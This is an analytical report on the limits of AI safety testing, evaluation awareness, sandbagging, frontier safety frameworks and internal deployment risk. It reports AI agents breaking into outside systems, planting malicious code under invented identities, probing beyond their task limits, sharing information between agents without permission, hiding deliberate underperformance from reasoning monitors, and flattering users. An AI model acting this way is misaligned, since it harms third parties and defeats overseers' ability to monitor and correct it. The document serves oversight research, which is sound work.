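The calculation is valid only if real use resembles the tests, and real use of a publicly released model usually doesn't. Repeating one scenario thousands of times gives a precise failure rate for that scenario only. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had Astra do a simulated research task 10,000 times, and Astra falsified data in 17 of the runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained what harm the bad data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. For the second set of runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of falsification in that task with that explanation.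 This bound has little bearing on whether Astra falsifies accounts or medical records.

Testers and users also want different things. The 54,218 coding tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and the company treats the result more as a signal about risk inside OpenAI than as a measure of safety among the public.

Deliberate attackers are a worse problem for the statistics, because they choose their inputs. If one prompt in a billion gets past the safeguards, ten thousand random tests will almost certainly miss it. But an attacker can see what the model refuses and change the prompt. Once he finds one that works, the safeguards fail almost every time he uses it, and if he posts it online, they fail as often for everyone who copies it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has examined, according to the British government's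 announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

Even an attacker without much skill can improve their odds by trying repeatedly. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Astra on 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads while working. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt would produce the 8.5% figure.

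### Scores that miss the real capability

Capability tests have a different weakness. Their scores are only lower bounds, and a model's true capability may be much higher. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a cyber test in which AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit, so a test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have understated what the model could do.

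Refusals can hide capability too. Astra scored 63% on one of OpenAI's tests of practical laboratory knowledge, well below the 80% expert level that OpenAI uses as a threshold. But the model had refused many of the questions, and counting every refusal as correct raises its score to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the safer choice.

The tests behind Astra's Critical rating are probably the best illustration. Irregular, an outside security company, saw Astra break many real products but recorded no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts gave it web access, up to 64 sub-agents and a lot of time. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then noticed that the version it had attacked lacked some of the finished product's protections, so they set Astra to work on the official release, which it broke after another 12 hours. The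 two teams attacked different targets and may not have meant the same thing by "hardened". Still, anyone who saw only Irregular's result would have had good reason to think the model fell short of Critical.

Tests can also overestimate what a model can do. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Astra got full marks on a public test of exploit-writing, but OpenAI suspects the score is inflated because in one task the model failed with the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different, known one. Overestimates are less dangerous than underestimates, but a developer that sees too many false alarms may start to explain away real ones.

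### Models that recognise the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, or at least write as if they suspect it. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one high effort setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that, because Astra showed so much awareness and there was so little time for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

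How much this matters depends on how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. If Astra recognised half the tests and behaved well in those only because of it, the true failure rate would be about twice the measured one. That is a modest correction, but nobody can be sure that Astra didn't suspect the other half too. OpenAI tried to check this in its simulation of employees' coding tasks by dropping every case in which either model had mentioned being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is fairly reassuring, but the method catches only suspicions that the model writes down.

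Astra can do more without written reasoning than earlier models could. AISI estimated that, working this way, it solves half of the competition maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, and solving maths problems is very different from recognising a test. But the result makes it harder to conclude that a model doesn't suspect a test just because its chain of thought doesn't mention one. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same objection to Anthropic's testing. It adds that models from one family did much of the grading, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The post praises the card's honesty about its limits and argues that some verdicts are too confident, but does not claim that the model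 is unsafe.

A model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In a capability test, this would make a dangerous model look harmless. Apollo looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.5 by letting the model learn that high scores might lead its developer to remove the capability or block the launch. GPT-5.5 still scored 99.6% or more. However, OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs of awareness in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples.

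OpenAI tested whether it could detect Astra sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on evaluations. Staff told the model to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When they also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its chain of thought for signs of sandbagging caught less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a set of software tasks, the same kind of monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate failures. OpenAI concludes that it would probably be unable to reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

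Astra underperformed on instruction, and nothing in these results indicates that it does so by its own choice. The results are therefore evidence about the detectors. If a developer detects no sandbagging, that is now little reason to believe a low score.

### From the test to the world

Many tests are easier than reality in one respect and harder in another. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds there might therefore fail against a company that is watching for attacks. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested.

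Small changes to a test can greatly change how a model behaves. Astra's 0% in the launch post came from a test with very hard hacking problems and an unauthorised shortcut nearby. AISI built a similar test around a difficult security exercise, in which previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), such as inventing identities to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

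Other AI models simulated the whole environment in AISI's test, so nothing real was harmed. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation and sometimes spotted flaws in it. It might have held back on a real network, but AISI does not know and says it is running follow-up experiments. Results from earlier models are not encouraging. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reported that reviewers found 19 out-of-scope actions across 122 AISI runs, some of which had real internet access. One of these actions was an attempt to put malicious code into a real project.

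Anthropic has raised one of its risk assessments because of incidents that its alignment tests had not predicted. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, repeated the company's view that its model Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, the risk that a model causes harm by acting against its developer's intentions. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm low instead of very low, citing recent incidents in its cyber evaluations. The change is small, and Anthropic deserves some credit for making it publicly.

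### Days to test, and few people to do it

Better tests take time, and outside testers had very little with Astra. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, five business days with the model. SecureBio narrowed its plans to fit and then got four, according to NPR. According to a voluntary standard that several testing organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Apollo had three days, with access to the model's reasoning for two of them. AISI ran out of time to test whether Astra could evade monitors while working as an agent, which is how many customers will use it.

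The browser attack took Astra 41 hours of work in total. One such run would take up more than half of Apollo's three days, even if the setup were ready on the first morning and nothing broke.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and that he expects this to get worse. OpenAI says the outside review of its gpt-oss experiments lasted several weeks. The company may have allowed more time because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

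Extra days would help less without qualified people to use them. By one estimate that NPR quotes, the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many of the qualified people have ties to the companies they assess. Some judgements are hard even for specialists. To decide what scores would signal a Critical biological capability, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts and held several rounds of internal discussion, and it still calls the four resulting thresholds preliminary. Astra scored below all four, but that result is only as reliable as the experts' guess about where the danger begins.

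### What testing still achieves

Red-teaming works very well on common failures, provided someone has thought of the scenario. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built the test with the unauthorised shortcut, and GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted targets in 55% of runs at maximum effort. A failure that frequent has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in five runs. Unfortunately, the idea for the test came from the incident. The test is now easy to repeat on every new model.

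Tests have also changed what companies do. For example, the August results on Astra led OpenAI to restrict work on the model. Mallen is sceptical about how far results generalise, but still sees fairly strong evidence from evaluations that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

Developers can also measure how hard their safeguards are to break, even if none are unbreakable. The time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly. This measure is more useful than a pass or fail because it can be compared with the time an attacker would be willing to spend. A safeguard that takes several hours to break would deter a curious teenager but probably not a criminal group. Comparisons between models need care, however. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts,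 for instance, consists of attacks designed to beat its older models, which gives a new model an advantage.

The best way to make up for the weakness of any single test is to combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model wrongly helps with 1 dangerous request in 1,000, and that a separate monitor misses 1 in 100 of those. If the two fail independently, only 1 request in 100,000 gets through. If the same requests defeat both, as many as 1 in 1,000 could get through. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to make it less likely that both fail together.

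For risks from the model itself, the evidence for Astra is less independent than that. OpenAI concedes that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor, but says it is confident in releasing it because Astra did better than its predecessor on alignment tests. One way to check whether a model behaved well only because it was being tested is to read its reasoning, but Astra can shape its reasoning on instruction much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. For passages of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 61% of the time, against 16% for Sol. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better, and the most sensitive of them caught almost everything when OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its systems. OpenAI's case is therefore fairly good for harm that requires a conspicuous act, such as disabling a monitor or copying the weights.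 It is weaker for deliberately wrong answers in capability tests, because they look just like honest mistakes.

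## Do companies keep to their own safety frameworks?

Test results protect people only if they change what the company does. Companies therefore put if-then commitments into their safety frameworks. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place or halt.

In 2025, Anthropic's rule on weapons required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon of mass destruction. These included classifiers to block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic activated the protections in May 2025, and says the rule spurred it to build stronger safeguards.

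A company commits to its safety framework before a launch is at stake. When a launch approaches, staff can point to a rule that executives have already accepted. But the company also sets the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and can change the rules.

### Where discretion comes in

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has gone through all four of those steps. Until February 2026, the policy set this threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would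 like.

Two weeks later Anthropic dropped that threshold. A model would cross the new one if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. In April Anthropic specified that "progress" meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it changed the definition again, to exclude cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but the overall rate of progress stays flat or slows.

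Suppose AI tools double the pace of research while a shortage of chips halves it. Progress continues at the old rate, so the model does not cross the threshold, even though it may be doing much of the research. Anthropic says it defined the threshold this way because the two effects might continue to cancel out, and it wants to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is a sensible aim, and the company openly admits that it has found the idea hard to define. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had judged the model to be below the old threshold. Still, outsiders have no good way to tell whether Anthropic chose its definition because the idea is hard to define or because the definition is convenient for the company.

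Test results are hard to interpret in biology too. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can neither rule out the danger nor prove it. OpenAI was in the same position with Astra in early August. By the time a laboratory study is finished, more powerful models are available. In such cases Anthropic, like OpenAI, has applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic used its discretion cautiously, but the rule was supposed to settle the question in advance and did not.

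A company with discretion over its own safety framework can fail in three ways. It can write a weak rule that requires little, weaken a rule that required more, or break a rule that is still in force.

### Weak rules

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on weak rules. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, the passages behind the score and the reasoning.

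Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found in the group on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards and security) | 21% | 54% |
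| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low scores alone could mean that the standard is unfair to a young industry, and the researchers grant that they may be natural at this stage. Falling short of the peer ceiling is harder to excuse, because at least one competitor has already made each promise it includes. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy long-established practice from other industries. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

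All twelve scored below 25% on risk tolerance, which is the probability and severity of harm that a company is prepared to accept. As a hypothetical example, a company might accept at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. If it later relaxed that limit, everyone could see the number change. Most frameworks instead use words such as "severe" and "acceptable", which a company can reinterpret without changing the text.

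METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, but its count includes clauses worded so loosely that they may never stop anything. According to Stelling and colleagues, most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who has the final say.

These scores measure only what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and scoring involved judgement. They work or worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, and one of them, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the proposal from which they took their criteria. A company with a different but sound approach might therefore score badly. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which had 33 indicators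 in six domains at the time of the study, grades companies on their wider safety practices, so its grades can't be compared directly with these percentages.

The scores also date from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote the framework that had come first.

### Weakened rules at Anthropic

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The promise to pause changed most.

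| Version | What Anthropic promised | When it could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | To pause if the required safeguards were not ready | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | "Not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | If a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
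| 3.0 (February 2026) | To delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards | In every other competitive situation |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, and to "strongly consider pausing" in other cases | In the other cases, whenever it decides to after considering a pause |

GovAI researchers point out that Anthropic's promise in the early versions of its framework was always conditional. Anthropic had put the exception in a footnote, and many readers took the promise as binding. GovAI faults the company for not correcting them.

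Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to delay only if it is comfortably ahead or if all its close competitors are being careful. Both promises apply only to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Neither covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is where the pressure to go ahead is greatest and is probably the most common situation. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

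Anthropic kept the protections it already had but weakened its commitments to future ones, especially security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. It used to require this security of itself at higher capability levels. It now includes it in its recommendations for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In place of the pause, Anthropic introduced regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company calls the roadmap's goals "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress on them. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this goal as completed in October 2026, almost three months early, after the company compared an automated system with several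 months of bounty results. A non-binding goal can therefore lead to real work, though this one took fairly few resources and did not require anyone to delay a launch.

Later revisions both strengthened and weakened oversight. In April Anthropic's outside trustees gained the power to request external review of risk reports. In July the company, which had promised to show the full reports to all staff with regular security clearance, reduced that promise to at least 200 employees. Anthropic explained that it was growing and that some of the information was highly sensitive, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice if a published report omits something important.

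The timing of some framework changes invites suspicion. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard in May 2025 and, in the same month, narrowed it to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to it. This argument is reasonable, and companies do learn what a rule requires when they have to apply it, but a rule doesn't constrain a company much if the company can change it just as it takes effect.

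### Weakened and tightened rules at OpenAI

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) called "a living document", ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025 OpenAI dropped that limit and allowed the release of models with High capability if they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that safety will depend increasingly on real-world safeguards as models improve. How much this loosened the rule depends on how well the safeguards work, since a High-capability model with sound safeguards may be no more dangerous to the public than a weaker model with none.

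The same update allowed OpenAI to "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical-level model if a rival had already released a similar one. There is some logic to this, since holding back a dangerous model may protect very few people once a similar one is on the market.

The clause does not allow OpenAI to raise the overall risk meaningfully, but small increases add up. Suppose a careless company raises the chance of a disaster by 1 percentage point a year. Five other companies then relax their safeguards, and each adds 0.2 points. Each can truthfully say it has added little, but together they have doubled the risk. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lead them to weaken their standards collectively.

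By August 2026 OpenAI was making its rules stricter. In May OpenAI (2026) had called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, after the Hugging Face attack and the first results from Astra, OpenAI said it needed to go beyond the framework and promised to "evolve" it. It also disclosed that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

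On 28 September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, so for at least six weeks outsiders had to piece the rules together from separate posts. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that used tools. Letting a company amend its rules can improve safety, since a fixed rule from April 2025 would have left this gap in monitoring open. But OpenAI closed the gap only after an attack, and it could loosen the new rules just as freely.

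Other companies have weakened their commitments too. Stelling and colleagues found several revisions that made commitments less specific or weaker without a clear justification. They add that when a company publishes no record of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that a third-party review had found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. Its one-sentence summary names neither the review nor the protocols, so it adds little to Stelling and colleagues' finding.

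### Broken rules

Clear breaches are harder to find. The best-documented ones are those that Anthropic reported itself. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, the company listed several ways in which it had fallen short:

- It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the rules required.
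- Some evaluations had left out basic methods of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.
- It had not designed the tests in one area to show that a model was a safe distance below the danger threshold, as the policy required.

Anthropic judged that these lapses had not made its models meaningfully less safe. The three-day delay was trivial, but leaving out basic methods was more serious because it makes a low test score less reassuring. The company concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make its policies more flexible. It then extended the deadline from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing, and replaced the specific safety margin with a more general requirement. Both changes may have been sensible, but they meant that the same conduct would no longer break the rules.

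Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, which also shows how much outsiders depend on a company to report its own lapses. Anthropic now commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed its main procedures. That review would catch a late evaluation but does not examine whether the company's decisions were safe.

Few breaches are known, but that is only weak evidence that companies comply. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to act "as appropriate", and a company that finds a precise rule too demanding can change the rule before breaking it.

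Critics disagree about whether version 3.0 broke a promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that it broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy and published the new version openly, so formally it weakened a rule rather than breaking one. That distinction would matter little, though, to someone who had joined the company because of the pause commitment.

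### The case for publishing rules early

Anthropic answers that it could not have written a lasting rule in 2023, when language models were essentially chat programs and nobody knew what safeguards a model several generations later would need. The company therefore defined the early levels in detail and left the later ones mostly blank. If it had waited until it understood the later risks better, it would have had no rule when its models reached ASL-3.

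Within months of Anthropic's early rule, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic believes these frameworks helped shape new laws in California, New York and the European Union. It also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, governments and other companies would be persuaded to act. Anthropic says this mostly didn't happen, partly because the test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case.

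Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and has published a defence of it. According to GovAI's summary, he argues that even the ASL-3 protections took great effort and that the highest level of security is not currently possible. RAND, a research organisation, says in a report cited by Anthropic that security at that level will probably require help from the national security community. If Anthropic had kept the old rule, it might have had to choose between stopping indefinitely and ignoring its own policy.

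According to GovAI, Anthropic also thinks the old rule gave it a bad incentive. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could require very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. The same problem applies to any framework in which a company judges its own models. Removing the pause weakens this incentive, but it does so by reducing the consequences of finding that a model has crossed a threshold.

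GovAI's researchers were at first rather negative about the new version but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting the new reports.

### If rivals continue

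The main reason Anthropic gives for dropping the pause is competition. It argues that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do, so the world could end up less safe if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued. The careless companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

A pause by one company reduces the overall risk only if delaying its own model removes more risk than letting rivals gain ground adds. Suppose the company's work adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster. Pausing helps if the rivals' gains would add only 0.3 points, but makes things worse if they would add 2. Nobody knows the real figures, and a company with a product to sell has an obvious reason to believe that its rivals' gains would add a lot of risk.

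The argument is weaker if rivals are already going as fast as they can, since one company's pause would not speed them up much. It also leaves out how a pause could influence others. GovAI's researchers think that stopping would be a credible sign that a company takes the danger seriously, and might push others to act. A risk report that calls the danger unacceptable but defends going ahead would not have the same effect. Every developer can also regard itself as the responsible one whose absence would make things worse, and if they all reason that way, none of them will stop.

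Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it feared that a careful company would pause while careless ones raced ahead. It acknowledged in February 2026 that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Even so, a leading developer can evidently take a short delay on its own despite competition. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company called the delay proactive and said no particular safety problem had caused it. Competition is a more convincing argument against an open-ended pause, which the old rule could have required.

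If the argument is correct, it is a reason for rules that bind every developer. Karnofsky had written in his defence of version 3.0 that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". GovAI's researchers answer that, by its own logic, Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation. By November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic already concedes in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety, and whether that case is good enough.

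## Why is a check before release not enough when models run all the time?

Under the safety frameworks, companies have to keep most of their promises just before they release a model. A check at that point protects the public well if people use the same model that staff tested, use it roughly as the testers expected, and if the model posed no risk to outsiders before release.

All of these conditions are now doubtful. Developers keep retraining and adjusting their models after launch, so customers may soon be using a version that nobody has fully tested. Agents can work for days and pick up new files, permissions and instructions along the way, which puts them in situations that no tester set up. Companies use models internally before releasing them, and some models never get a release date. Developers also give models tools during training, so a model may be able to affect the outside world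 before it is finished.

### An update that passed its checks

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update passed the checks before release.

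OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Staff often tried many small changes separately, then merged them into one update and tested the merged model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers, and the April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

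The merged model did well on automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version so the company can compare it with the old one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had no figures to support this. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not added a test for it to the release process. It released the model because the users in the A/B test liked it, and later admitted that this was a mistake.

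The A/B test was almost certain to miss this fault because OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the basis of the new training signal. If training taught the model to win approval through flattery, the flattery would also improve its test results, and a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in them. The expert testers were judging something other than user approval, so their unease was stronger evidence than it seemed.

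Nobody at OpenAI appears to have broken a rule. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and the company measured problems such as deception mainly to track its progress. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A change the company expected to be too subtle to announce could therefore affect a huge number of people, and OpenAI finished rolling it out a day after starting.

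OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good. These are sensible changes, but someone has to decide whether to block the launch at every update. Five major updates a year means one about every ten weeks, and an independent evaluation lasting 20 working days would take up four of those weeks. The findings of that evaluation, or of an outside audit, would start to go out of date at the next update.

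### Models without a release date

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a research model that the company meant to keep internal. Because the model never came up for release, a rule that applies only at launch would not have covered it.

In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the risk of internal AI deployment to that of a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were never on board. Carmakers, by contrast, can crash prototypes on a closed track without hurting strangers.

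Companies also tend to run internal models with fewer protections than they give to customers. Alan Chan of GovAI said in a briefing that models inside the companies often have not had much safety testing, and that published evaluations may not represent how the companies use these models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan did not tie this to a specific case, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safeguards were off when their models broke into other organisations.

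After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure during a hacking exercise. That tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. This lowers the risk to customers, but it also makes results for the finished product a poor guide to the risk inside the company.

Some of that risk comes from the release check itself, because testers need a model with weakened safeguards and good tools. The July attack began during a cybersecurity evaluation of this kind. Companies would know less about their models if they skipped these tests, so they have to treat them as hazardous work with its own precautions.

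Behaviour can also worsen during training. OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the July model and found that, as the run went on, agents more often probed systems beyond the limits of their task and more often passed information to other agents without permission. Training had reinforced some of the cheating. Staff who tested an early checkpoint would probably have seen better behaviour than the final model showed.

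An internal model can do harm without escaping. Transformer reports that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal code a hundredfold in six months, and that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's code. A model used this way could distort an experiment or hide an unwelcome result, and staff might then rely on its work when they judge the next model. Such interference is hard to spot in research because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. An employee with bad intentions could also do harm, because they may have access to a model that rarely refuses.

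The written rules have been slow to cover any of this. OpenAI applies the risk process in its governance framework to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* recorded no public plan at OpenAI or Meta for controlling AI models that might act against the company. OpenAI had promised safeguards for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability, but gave only examples of what they might be.

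Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a United States review framework that reportedly includes a 30-day window in which a submitted model stays in a high-security environment and the developer's own employees have limited access to it. That would reduce internal use during the review, but it would not cover the months of training and testing before submission.

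### Rare events among many agents

Even a very reliable agent becomes a concern when a company runs enough copies for long enough. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a company runs 30,000 agents and that each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of a serious unauthorised act, such as breaking into another organisation's computers. Over 30 days,

expected acts = 30,000 × 0.000001 × 30 = 0.9

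chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.9) ≈ 59%

The exponent, 900,000, is the number of agent-days, or 30,000 agents times 30 days.

| Period | Expected serious acts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.03 | 3% |
| 30 days | 0.9 | 59% |
| 90 days | 2.7 | 93% |
| 1 year | 11 | over 99.9% |

No release test could realistically confirm that the rate is this low. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 million agent-days without a single failure, which would take 1,000 test agents more than eight years. The company's whole fleet would complete that many in 100 days, but in real use, so the company would learn the true rate only by exposing people to the risk of failure.

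The calculation treats the agents as independent, which they aren't. They may be copies of one model, so a bad update or a misleading instruction can affect thousands of them at once. They can also influence each other. In July, agents that were supposed to work alone shared their discoveries, and some dropped their objections after another agent told them to go ahead.

Suppose the average stays at 0.9 acts a month, but a shared cause makes the acts always come in groups of 300. The chance of any acts in a given month falls from 59% to 0.3%, but when they do occur, 300 agents misbehave together. Assuming that agents act independently therefore makes incidents look more frequent and smaller than they are, and a company may learn very little from a quiet year about the incident it should fear most.

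Harm also depends on how long an incident lasts. OpenAI began stopping the runs eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face. If an agent broke into ten accounts an hour, it would reach 1,920 accounts in eight days, but only 10 if staff stopped it after one hour. A release test cannot shorten an incident, because it affects only how often incidents begin.

### What can take the place of a single check

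The obvious remedy is to keep checking while the model runs. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, describes two stages. At a minimum, companies would log all internal use of frontier models, search the logs for signs of deception or other misbehaviour, and investigate what they find. The second stage adds controls that can intervene in the most urgent cases as they happen. Reading logs afterwards can reveal a pattern and help prevent the next incident, but only these controls can shorten an incident already under way.

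OpenAI has moved towards the second stage. Since the July attack, it has required monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For models in Astra's class, the requirement covers all tool use.

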